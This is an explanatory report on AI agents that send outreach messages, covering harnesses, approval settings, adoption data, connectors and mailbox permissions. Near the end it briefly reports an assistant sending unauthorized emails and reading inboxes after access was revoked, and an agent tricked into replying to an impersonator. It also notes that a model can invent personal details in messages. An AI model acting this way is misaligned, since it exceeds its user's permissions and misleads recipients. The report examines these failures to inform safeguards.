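# AI agents for professional messaging and outreach, and the reliability of browser automation

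## What it means to hand outreach to an AI agent

Outreach means sending messages to people who did not ask for them, such as sales pitches, recruiting notes, event invitations and interview requests. For most of the history of email, people either wrote each message by hand or wrote one and had a program send it to a list. Since late 2024, technology companies have offered AI agents that take a person's description of the result they want, then find the people to contact, write and send the messages, and follow up.

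For example, an organiser planning a two-day workshop on flood forecasting might want to invite 200 specialists. The organiser can reach 140 of them by email. The other 60 have no public email address, but they have profiles on a professional networking site where members can message each other. The organiser gives an AI agent the date, place and programme, along with access to the organiser's email and networking accounts, and asks it to fill the workshop.

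### Agent, harness and tool call

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal a user has set. Researchers disagree about what counts as one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four tests instead of choosing among the existing definitions. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, change something beyond the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it had to take at least three actions without step-by-step direction and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) give a similar list in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* and add that users need to be able to supervise an agent, interrupt it and repair its work. They also warn that many products sold as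 "AI agents" may not fully have any of these properties.

A language model by itself produces only text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, such as "send this text to this address". OpenAI explains that the model proposes the call but cannot execute it. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the model's actions, supplies it with information and sets its limits. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop.

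In one turn of the loop, the agent might email the 37th specialist on the list. The harness gives the model the organiser's instructions, that specialist's entry and the results of earlier steps. The model returns a request that names the mail tool and fills in an address, a subject line and a body. The harness checks the request against its limits and passes it to the mail service. It then gives the model a message number if the service accepted the email, or an error if it did not, and the model proposes the next step. If the networking site offers no tool for messages, the agent can use the website itself by reading pages, clicking and typing, which makes it a browser agent.

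An organiser can restrain an agent through the model's instructions or through the harness. If the instructions say "do not send anything without my permission", the model will probably comply. A harness can hold every send request until the organiser clicks a button, which does not depend on the model complying. Cloudflare, which hosts software for other firms, lists approval flows among the things a harness usually handles.

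### How an agent differs from older tools

Software did parts of this work before AI agents. A mail merge copies one letter to a list of people and fills in details such as name and employer from a spreadsheet. A scripted sequence adds a timetable and a few fixed rules, such as sending the invitation on Monday, sending a reminder after five days to anyone who has not replied, and stopping when a reply arrives. A chatbot that only drafts can write a new letter for each person, but someone has to copy it into a mail program and send it. An agent makes some decisions during the run, whereas with a mail merge or a scripted sequence a person makes them all beforehand.

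Suppose one of the 200 specialists changed employer last month, so the address on the organiser's list no longer works. The mail merge sends the letter to the dead address. The scripted sequence can register the failed delivery and stop. The chatbot can't help until the organiser pastes in the error message. Because an agent chooses its own next steps, it can search for the specialist's new page, find an address there, correct the list and resend the invitation, but it can also find the page of someone with the same name and invite the wrong person.

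Products for companies often mix the types. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 13 were business platforms, where a customer typically lays out a workflow and lets a model act within some of its steps. How much such a product behaves like an agent depends on which decisions the customer leaves to the model. A scripted sequence is still scripted when a language model writes the opening line, because the model doesn't determine who receives the message or when.

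### The stages of an outreach job

An outreach job has seven stages, and each works on what the earlier ones produced.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Choose recipients | The purpose of the event, the criteria for a suitable guest, existing contacts | A list of 200 names with a reason and a channel for each |
| Gather facts | The list, public web pages, past correspondence | Notes on each person's current post and recent work, with an address or profile |
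| Write | The notes, the details of the event, examples of the organiser's style | 200 drafts |
| Send | The drafts, the addresses, access to the organiser's accounts | A delivered message or an error for each person |
| Record | The responses of the mail service and the networking site | A log of who received what, when and by which channel |
| Follow up | The log, the replies so far, a rule on how long to wait and how often to write | Reminders to people who have not answered |
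| Handle replies | Incoming messages, the details of the event, the organiser's calendar | Answers, an updated guest list, questions for the organiser |

A mistake at one stage in the table carries into the stages below it. If the agent confuses two hydrologists with the same name while it gathers facts, the letter may be very well written, but it will praise one of them for the other's paper, and the later stages are unlikely to reveal the error.

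Following up depends on an accurate record of which messages were delivered. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells people who test agents to distinguish between an agent's final statement that it has booked a flight and the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For the organiser, the outcome is what the mail service and the networking site delivered. If the log lists 20 failed messages as sent, 20 specialists will get a reminder about an invitation they never saw. The opposite error may lead to specialists getting the invitation twice.

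Replies are the least predictable stage because they depend on other people. One specialist might accept on condition that the organiser pays the train fare. If the agent agrees, it has made a promise on the organiser's behalf. Another might decline and suggest a colleague who is not on the list. If the agent writes to the colleague, it has expanded the task it was given. The organiser's original request was to fill the room, and it is unclear from that whether the agent may do either.

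### Four degrees of delegation

The organiser can choose how much of the work to keep. For outreach, the important choice is what a person sees before a message is sent, and there are four main options.

At the most cautious setting, the agent may choose the recipients, research them and write all 200 invitations, but the organiser sends them. Under per-message approval, the agent also sends each message once the organiser has reviewed and approved it. This is thorough but slow. At 30 seconds a message, reviewing 200 invitations takes an hour and 40 minutes, not counting reminders or replies.

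Batch approval saves time because the organiser checks only the list, the text shared by all the invitations and perhaps ten finished examples before releasing the whole set. If the agent has written a personal paragraph for each specialist, the organiser has approved 190 paragraphs that no one has read. In the most autonomous arrangement, the agent sends messages on its own under standing instructions, and the organiser finds out afterwards what it sent.

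General scales of autonomy are a little too coarse to describe outreach. Staufer and colleagues draw on one that classes the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An organiser who reads every invitation and one who approves 200 after reading ten are both approvers on this scale, though they run very different risks.

A single job can also combine several settings. The organiser might approve the invitations as a batch, let the agent send reminders without approval because their wording hardly varies, and have it only draft replies when a specialist asks about money. Current products allow for this. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the sensitive steps for which a user can make the agent ask permission. Other limits depend on the model's judgement. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September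 2026, says that Astra fills routine gaps from context and, where appropriate, proceeds on sensible assumptions if the user does not answer a question, but waits on consequential decisions. An organiser who relies on that behaviour needs the model to class an invitation to a senior official as consequential, whereas an explicit permission setting applies however the model classes it.

More checking places a burden on users. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial products, Operator and Manus, for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday. The participants generally finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple. But they struggled with how much the agents communicated, and with agents that acted as though users trusted them before they had established any credibility. These problems are hard to fix together, because the obvious remedy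 for misplaced trust is to show the user more.

### Why sending differs from drafting

Staufer and colleagues make the general point that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. If an agent only drafts outreach messages, the organiser can catch its errors before pressing Send, and a bad draft wastes a few minutes of the organiser's time. If the agent also sends the messages and the harness provides no check, its errors go straight to a specialist who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

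The message also carries the organiser's name and comes from the organiser's account. The specialist has no particular reason to suspect that the organiser didn't write it, since most agents do not tell third parties by default that they are AI, according to the same index. A specialist who is praised for someone else's paper will think the organiser was careless, and will remember it when the organiser next writes.

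The organiser also usually cannot take the message back. Some mail programs hold an email for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. After that, the recipient has the email, and the organiser can only send a correction, which is another message the recipient did not ask for.

The longer the list, the more likely the agent is to make a mistake somewhere in it. If each of 200 invitations independently has a 1% chance of a serious individual mistake, such as the wrong name, the organiser should expect two such mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An error rate that would pass unnoticed in ordinary correspondence is therefore likely to embarrass somebody at this scale. Mistakes in the shared text are worse, because a wrong date in a paragraph that every invitation contains makes all 200 wrong. Reading ten invitations before release would expose the wrong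 date, but would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of two misnamed specialists.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which announced the company's first browser agent, says the agent should ask for approval before significant actions, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Operator also required the user to supervise it closely on email sites.

### From browser previews to personal agents

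The products that let ordinary users delegate in this way are about two years old. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called it the first frontier model to offer this in public beta, but also "at times cumbersome and error-prone". It had trouble scrolling and dragging. The company advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks and warned that the new ability might be used for familiar threats such as spam. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) recounts that Google and Microsoft announced their own agents before the end of 2024.

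Operator followed on 23 January 2025, at first only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. It worked in its own browser and handed control back to the user for logins and payment details. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI built it into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent". Users could pause a task, ask for a progress summary, or stop the task and keep the partial results, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. Other companies were also developing agents, and 24 of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues either first appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

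During 2026 the emphasis shifted from the browser towards accounts that the user connects directly. TheWinCentral, a small technology site, reported around June that ChatGPT users could now review an email and send it through Gmail from the chat window instead of copying the text across. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for long jobs across apps and files. A later item on the MacRumors page for *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) describes a link to Apple's iCloud Mail that lets ChatGPT search messages, look up contacts and send email.

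The personal agents of autumn 2026 go further because they keep working when the user is away. Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, invited people to treat it like a chief of staff, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. Each Dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and the user can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). A Dot uses read-only tools for research it starts on its own, and users can set rules that block an action or require approval for it.

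Dots were initially available on expensive plans, but on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). The article lists sending emails among the things a Dot can do without a fresh request, provided the user has connected the account. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests that a Dot can keep looking for sales leads as a small business grows, which makes choosing whom to contact an ongoing task for the agent. Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses so that a user can forward a thread and ask for help with it.

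## Who uses agents for outreach and what results they get

About half of sales professionals report that their teams use AI agents, but people appear to use agents to send messages far less often than to search, summarise or draft. Little is known about whether an agent's messages get better results than a person's. Estimates of adoption vary widely because some researchers ask people what they use, some look at what people ask an agent to do, and others count the tools that developers download.

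### What sales teams report

The highest figures come from Salesforce, which sells AI agents. For its *State of Sales* report, it surveyed 4,050 sales professionals in 22 countries in August and September 2025. Of these, 54% said their teams already used AI agents, and another 34% expected to start within two years.

Teams most commonly used agents to fulfill orders, track how much customers use a product, create quotes and manage commissions. Prospecting, which means finding and approaching possible customers, came fifth. Of the 54% of teams that use agents, 34% used them for prospecting, or roughly 18% of all teams. This figure doesn't show how many teams have agents that send messages on their own, because a salesperson could report using an agent for prospecting whether it compiles a list of companies or writes to them overnight.

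It is easy to see why sales teams would want agents to do cold outreach. Among sales representatives, 47% called it one of the worst parts of the job, and the same share thought their team lacked the time for it.

Salesforce also found that respondents whose revenue had risen substantially over the year were 1.7 times as likely to use prospecting agents as those whose revenue had stayed flat or fallen. Agents may have contributed to that growth, but growing companies also have more money to spend on new software, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't separate the two explanations.

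Account counts are even weaker evidence of how many people use agents for outreach. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in its first six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some may have tried it only once, and others may use it only to book restaurants. OpenAI's Dots probably had fewer users in the autumn, when only the expensive plans included them.

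### What people ask agents to do

Usage logs record behaviour more directly. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) examined requests to the agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Most of the researchers work for Perplexity. They randomly sampled 100,000 of the agent's users and had a classifier sort all of those users' requests by purpose.

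| Area | Share of all agent requests | Share of all agent requests that involved sending |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 5.73% | 0.55% |
| Social media and messaging | 6.69% | 1.39% |
| Professional networking | 3.56% | 1.12% |
| Total | 15.98% | 3.06% |

About one request in six concerned email, messaging or networking, with each request counted in only one area, but only about one in 33 asked the agent to send something. In email, people asked the agent to delete messages or unsubscribe from mailing lists about three times as often as to send an email.

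About 31% of requests on professional networking sites included sending a message or an invitation to connect, while 10% of email requests included sending an email. LinkedIn accounted for 93% of the networking requests. One possible reason for the difference is that mail merge already makes it easy to email many people, whereas someone writing to 60 members of a networking site may have to open 60 profiles without an agent. People in business development and sales also used the agent more than average, making up 1.2% of Comet's users but 2.1% of the agent's requests.

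The figures could understate outreach for several reasons. Yang and colleagues left out business accounts, where much sales work presumably happens. They counted a request to message 50 people as a single request. They also dropped the rare requests that set off more than one browser session or call to an outside service, as a bulk mailing might well do. On the other hand, many of the messages in the table probably went to friends and colleagues, which isn't outreach. Even when the classifier had the general area right, it agreed with human labels on the specific task 81% of the time, which is a lot of error for categories that hold around 1% of requests.

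The logs are also more than a year old, and habits have changed since. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines Codex, an OpenAI agent that began as a programming tool and now handles other office work. Several of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for OpenAI. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. Most people still used only ChatGPT. Among people who had used either product in the four weeks to 11 June, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation.

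In those organisations, sales, marketing and recruiting staff used Codex heavily to produce documents and other written outputs, which Johnston and colleagues call knowledge artifacts. Some of these may have been drafts of outreach messages, but a draft is not evidence that Codex sent the message.

At OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting produced almost none of their AI output through Codex in January. The share rose to about 20% by early April and roughly 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its employees can use as much AI as they like, so other employers should not expect the same growth. Still, such a rapid change suggests that a low figure from 2025 could be badly out of date by now.

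### Tools that act

The tools that developers download give an indirect view of what agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, all of which use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period.

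Stein measured use by downloads and could match them to about 42,000 of the tools. A download does not show that an agent ever called the tool, or for what purpose. Tools for software work make up 67% of the collection and 90% of the downloads, so much of the rise probably reflects agents that edit code and files. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser, drove the increase. Outreach is hard to identify in this data because an agent can use one of these tools to write to someone on a networking site even though nobody labelled it as a messaging tool. Among tools for high-stakes actions that people use all over the world, the most used was a connector for Google Workspace, which can send email and change who has access to files.

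*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) takes a similar approach with the agent configurations that people publish on GitHub. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher on its adoption index, but occupations that require at least a master's degree scored lower than those that require a bachelor's. Whether existing AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks mattered more than pay or education. If this pattern holds for outreach, adoption should rise as more agents get access to mail and messaging accounts, which Dots and Muse users can now give their agents.

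### What people want to hand over

Communication is, in principle, among the things people are most willing to delegate to AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each respondent considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. For communication, 25.3% chose "the entire amount", the highest share in any area, followed by travel at 21.1%. The share for workplace and professional support was only 11.1%.

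The 25.3% figure may not apply to an organiser's invitations. The five communication tasks were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service, and none involved writing to strangers. Businesses expect to hear from customers about appointments and service requests, and a mistake mostly affects the person who delegated the task, whereas a bad invitation also affects the specialist who receives it.

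Respondents described what they wanted more cautiously than the headline figure suggests. In about a quarter of the usable answers, they asked the AI both to act and to assist or work alongside them. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". On average, respondents trusted an AI agent less than a human worker or a team of humans and AI. They were answering about imagined agents. Nearly nine in ten also described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so people in general may be warier.

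For *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 work task descriptions by how much an agent could do with the technology of October 2026. They estimated that agents could take over at least part of the tasks that fill 35.2% of working time worldwide, but could fully take over tasks that fill only 2.5%. In the partial cases, a person must still perform an essential step or check the work before anyone uses it. For example, an organiser might approve the list and the wording before an agent sends 200 invitations. The ratings cover only technical feasibility, so they don't show how many organisers work this way.

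### Whether agent outreach works

Good evidence on results is scarce, and companies that sell agents publish many of the available numbers. In *State of Sales*, a Salesforce executive writes that the company's own agents contacted 130,000 neglected leads in four months and created 3,200 opportunities, a rate of about 2.5%. A lead is a person or company that might buy, and an opportunity is a possible sale that seems worth pursuing. Since Salesforce had been neglecting these leads, the agents may well have brought in business that it would otherwise have missed.

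The figure doesn't show how many of the 3,200 opportunities came from the agents' work, because there was no comparison group. Many leads have already shown some interest, such as by filling in a form, and some would have come back without a message. If 2% of the leads would have become opportunities anyway, they would account for 2,600 of the 3,200, leaving 600 for the agents. Salesforce could have measured the agents' effect by not contacting a random tenth of the leads. The result also doesn't show whether human salespeople would have done better with the same leads, or whether a simple scripted sequence would have done as well.

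Reply rates can depend more on who receives a message than on how well it is written. Suppose that 40% of people who attended an organiser's last workshop reply to an invitation, but only 5% of strangers do. With equally well-written invitations, a list of 80 past guests and 120 strangers would bring 38 replies, or 19%, while a list of 20 past guests and 180 strangers would bring 17, or 8.5%. An organiser who started using an agent and inviting more strangers at the same time might blame the agent's writing for the lower reply rate. Similarly, a vendor can advertise an impressive reply rate because its customers mostly write to people they already know.

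Bad addresses also distort the reply rate. If 40 of the 200 invitations bounce and 16 people reply, the rate is 8% of messages sent or 10% of messages delivered. Salesforce found that 46% of sales professionals with agents believed poor data had hurt their sales. The most common data problems among teams with agents were manual errors and duplicate records.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Trained Miniatures* (2025), a paper on using small language models for sales, lists four measures for outreach email: the share of recipients who open the message, click a link in it, reply, or unsubscribe. An agent can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a subject line such as "Your flood paper" might persuade many specialists to open the email, then annoy them when it turns out to be an invitation. Open rates are also unreliable because senders usually detect opens through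 a small image in the message, and some mail programs load images whether or not anyone reads the text.

Replies are more meaningful, but they include requests to be removed from the list. For a workshop, the most useful measure is how many suitable people accept and then attend. Acceptances are fewer and take longer to count, which may be one reason marketing material tends to quote other figures. It is also useful to count complaints and unsubscribe requests, because an agent that writes to ten times as many people could fill the room despite a lower reply rate, while irritating many more specialists.

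A randomised trial deals with most of these problems because chance decides who gets which version, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes one at Mercari, an online marketplace. Its researchers emailed people who had recently stopped using the app. One group received titles from a fixed template, and the other received titles from a language model. The researchers tracked purchases as well as opens, clicks and unsubscriptions, so they could tell if a catchy title attracted attention without leading to sales.

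This is a sound way to compare email titles, but the organiser's problem is quite different. The recipients were former or lapsed users who, according to the researchers, still engaged with the company's emails. The model wrote only the title and did not choose the recipients, research them, follow up or answer questions. A success at Mercari would support letting a language model suggest subject lines for emails to past guests, but it would be weak evidence of how a hydrologist responds to an unexpected message from an agent.

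The organiser could run a small trial by having an agent write to 100 specialists picked at random and writing personally to the other 100, but 200 people are too few for a clear answer. If the true reply rates were 20% for the organiser and 30% for the agent, a standard statistical test would detect the difference just over a third of the time. The organiser would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and thousands to detect a difference of a few percentage points. A firm that runs many campaigns could reach those numbers, but a single user's impression that "the agent gets more replies" is very weak evidence.

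There is better evidence that AI saves time on email. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a study of language models that act as gatekeepers, cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which workers with access to a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. Johnston and colleagues describe what is probably the same experiment, by Dillon and colleagues (2025), and note limited evidence that the tool changed the amount or mix of tasks workers did. Saving two hours a week is a real benefit for an organiser, but it doesn't show whether recipients were glad to get the messages.

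### Persuasion in conversation

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, examined AI persuasion in a different setting. It reported that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This is weak evidence that agents will treble the response to cold email, though a vendor could easily present it that way. The hard part of cold email is getting the recipient to notice the message, open it, believe that it is genuine and decide to answer. In a conversation, the AI already has the other person's attention and can respond to objections as they come up, whereas an unsolicited email gets one attempt, usually among dozens of other messages.

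Suppose 20 of the organiser's 200 specialists write back with questions. If the organiser would persuade four of them to come and an agent could persuade 12, the agent would add eight guests, a large gain for a small workshop. That gain depends on an advantage in raising donations carrying over to getting busy people to travel to a two-day event, and the 180 people who never answered would be unaffected. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to handling replies than to sending invitations. A persuasive agent also makes handling replies riskier, because it may talk people into accepting on terms the organiser never offered.

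### How recipients react

Recipients may not object to AI outreach as much as senders fear, according to Microsoft's *AI in the inbox*. The company surveyed 45 businesses and found that 33 (73%) were comfortable with AI agents doing outreach and five were neutral. Microsoft counts both groups in its "84% who didn't mind—or even preferred—AI", provided the message was relevant, concise and respectful.

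With only 45 businesses, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 59% and 84%, even if Microsoft had chosen them at random. Microsoft acknowledges that the sample leaned towards customers who were more proficient with AI and were buying software or logistics products, and that the questions concerned routine, low-value sales between businesses. Microsoft also uses the same page to promote an agent it sells for emailing sales leads. Most importantly, respondents were describing what they thought of AI outreach in general, which doesn't show how they would respond to an actual email.

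The findings on what respondents wanted from any sender are more useful. Respondents checked who had written to them, looked companies up on LinkedIn and judged emails by their subject lines. They wanted to discuss prices, payment or sensitive data with a person. They also defined consent as opting in, which is hard to reconcile with the 84%, because recipients of unsolicited outreach have not opted in. The respondents may have been thinking of companies they already dealt with.

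People can react worse to suspected AI use than to actual use. *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) examined the short replies that software suggests during text chats. Participants rated conversation partners who used these suggestions as closer and more cooperative, but rated partners they suspected of using them more negatively. The participants were already talking to each other, so the findings may not apply to a stranger's email. Still, an invitation that praises a specialist's work in warm but generic terms raises this suspicion, and the specialist is likely to hold it against the organiser.

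Microsoft advises companies to state clearly that an email is AI-generated while making its tone and quality indistinguishable from a person's. Disclosure seems sensible for an organiser too, whether or not the law requires it, because a specialist who learns at the start that an agent wrote the invitation has less reason to feel deceived later. Disclosure might also reduce replies, but neither Microsoft's survey nor the chat experiment measured that effect for unsolicited email.

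*Need or Reputation?* describes email agents that can manage a person's inbox and answer messages under that person's instructions. If a specialist uses one, an organiser's agent could be writing to another agent, which might discard the invitation, summarise it or send a polite acknowledgement. An acknowledgement would raise the organiser's reply rate even if the specialist never saw the invitation.

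## Sending through mail and messaging tools

An agent can send an email by calling one of the mail service's tools or by operating the mailbox in a browser. Calling a tool takes fewer steps and usually returns a clear result. Current models seldom have trouble making the call. More often, they put the wrong message in a valid request or rely on a contact list that doesn't match the mailbox.

### One invitation, step by step

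Suppose the agent has reached Anna Berg, a hydrologist on the organiser's list. It calls a tool that looks up her contact record, and the harness returns her name, employer, email address and the notes from the research stage. The model then picks a tool for sending and fills in the fields. A simplified request might look like this:

```
tool:     send_message
to:       anna.berg@hydrology.example
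subject:  Invitation to a flood forecasting workshop, 14-15 May
body:     Dear Dr Berg, I am organising a two-day workshop on ...
thread:   none (start a new conversation)
```

The model can fill in a message's fields because each tool comes with a description. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard requires every tool to have a name and a schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. A mail tool's schema might require an address, a subject and a body, and leave the thread optional.

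Next, the harness checks whether it may pass the request on. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call and should see its contents first. Developers don't have to follow these recommendations. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter opened a "Details" view to read the exact email, clicked "Allow", and received it in a work inbox seconds later, though ChatGPT failed to attach a file.

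The mail service then accepts or rejects the message. If the request was malformed or named a tool that doesn't exist, the model is unlikely to recover. Other errors come with an explanation that the model can use to try again. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that entered people's names instead of their email addresses. The tool returned an "Invalid email address" error, and the agent looked up the addresses and sent the message. The tool could catch this mistake because a name doesn't have the form of an address, but it would have accepted the address of another person with the same name.

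If the service accepts the message, it usually returns an identifier, which the agent should save in its log. Acceptance doesn't prove that Berg received the message. If the address is dead, a bounce notice may arrive in the organiser's inbox some minutes later, and the agent will miss it unless it checks there. If the connection fails before the service responds, the agent can't tell whether a second attempt would send a duplicate.

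The thread field matters more for reminders, because the model has to supply the original conversation's identifier to put a reminder beneath the invitation. MCP doesn't keep track of earlier calls, so the model must keep track of these identifiers itself. If it mixes up two of them, Berg's reminder could end up in a conversation with somebody else.

### Connectors

A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and a service such as Gmail. Many connectors use an MCP server, which Google's *MCP Reference* describes as a proxy that translates a service's responses into a form an AI application can use. Because MCP is a common standard, developers don't have to build a separate link between every agent and every mail service. Google opened a public preview of its own server for Gmail and its other office products to developers on 1 May 2026.

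Two connectors to the same mailbox can allow different actions. The tools Google lists for its Gmail server can search, label and create drafts, but none can send an email. Anthropic's Gmail connector includes tools to send, reply, forward, create filters and move conversations to the bin. An organiser who wants an agent only to write drafts can choose a connector with no send tool, but this prevents sending only if the agent can't also open Gmail in a browser.

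Developers can label tools to help a harness decide when to ask for permission. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes labels for whether a tool only reads data, whether it destroys anything, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it connects to outside systems. The labels are hints, and many servers omit them. A harness should assume the riskiest value for any missing label, but some harnesses are less strict about this.

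Even an accurate label can mislead in outreach. The project advises developers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something. Sending an email deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably give a send tool that label. A harness that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would then let the agent send every invitation without asking.

### What the organiser grants by linking a mailbox

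When the organiser links a Gmail account, Google shows a consent screen listing the permissions the app is requesting. Developers can choose from a range of permissions, and the main ones affect the workshop in quite different ways.

| Permission | What it allows | What it means for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Send only | Send email for the user | Enough for the invitations, but the agent can't check for replies |
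| Read only | View messages and settings | The agent can track replies but can't write to anyone |
| Drafts and sending | Manage drafts and send email | Suits a drafting assistant, though it also permits sending |
| Read, compose and send | All of the above, but no immediate permanent deletion | Enough for the whole job, with access to the rest of the organiser's mail |
| Full access | Everything, including immediate permanent deletion | More than outreach needs |

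None of these Google permissions lets an app write drafts without also letting it send them. If the organiser wants an assistant that only drafts, the connector or the harness has to block sending. Following up requires far more access than sending does. To find 20 replies about a workshop, the agent needs permission to read a mailbox that may also hold medical letters and salary discussions. ChatGPT requests the permission to read, compose and send, according to Notebookcheck.

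The AI product has its own permission settings in addition to Google's. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. Claude asks before sending each email by default, but Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude can send emails without asking in Auto mode unless an automated check flags the action. Anthropic warns that this check "can miss risky actions". In company accounts, the owner decides whether employees may turn off approval for sending.

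Switching ChatGPT to "Always ask" changes when it needs approval, but it doesn't withdraw the access that Google granted. Disconnecting the account stops future access, though OpenAI notes that existing chats and saved memories remain until the user deletes them. The organiser can also remove the app from the Google account itself. This is the safer way to end access, since testers of the assistant Instinct found that it still read their inboxes after they had revoked permission, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026).

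### When a valid request is the wrong message

A successful tool call is very weak evidence that the agent did the right thing. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox. With the best model, 99.7% of tool calls ran without an error, but the agent completed only 33.5% of the tasks. The models were not the newest and some tasks needed tools the agents lacked, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the low completion rate.

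Agents have become much better at finding the right address. Styles and Miller (2026) found in *WorkBench Revisited* that harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of office tasks with GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% with Claude Fable 5. Some older models copied the sample address from a tool's description instead of looking up the real one, but this mistake has almost disappeared. The test inbox held just 500 emails, and the tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. A real mailbox is likely to be harder, particularly when a name matches two plausible people.

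Suppose there are two hydrologists named Anna Berg, one in Oslo and one in Vienna. The agent in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* wrote itself a rule to choose the best match by exact name, city or most recent contact, and to ask the user if the choice was still unclear. This is sensible for messages to colleagues, but the most recent contact is a poor guide in outreach. An organiser may have emailed the Oslo Berg last week about something else and want the Vienna Berg for her research. It would be better to save each author's address with their paper during the research stage, so the agent never has to choose by name when it sends.

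An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In one test from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), an ordinary agent replied to an outsider who used a colleague's name.

Messaging platforms may make it harder for an agent to work out who or what a request refers to. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a test of agents on personal applications, found that most models did best on email and had more difficulty with social media and collaboration tools, partly for this reason. An invitation to the wrong profile on the networking site would look as successful in the log as one to the right profile.

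Fields can also hold the wrong information while satisfying the schema. A contact list might have "Hydrology Department" in the first-name column, so the message begins "Dear Hydrology". Putting a group of specialists in the CC field instead of BCC would reveal their addresses to one another. The tool can check that a field contains text or an address, but not that the organiser meant to put it there.

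The body of the email has even less protection, because almost any text is valid. If the organiser's template has a place for a recent paper but the notes on Berg don't mention one, the model may invent a plausible title. An organiser approving dozens of emails probably wouldn't notice the mistake, but Berg would see it at once. The harness could require a source from the research notes for each personal detail, and the agent could leave the sentence out if there isn't one.

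Replying carries a different risk, that of reaching people the sender didn't mean to include. If Berg answers the invitation and copies in two colleagues, the organiser's reply to all also goes to them, including any comment about her travel costs. Group addresses are harder to notice because a single address may deliver the message to 40 people. tianpan.co's *The Reply-All That Wasn't* (2026), a post on a software blog, recommends logging how many people the agent intended to write to and how many received the message. The second number has to come from the mail system, because the request may contain only one address.

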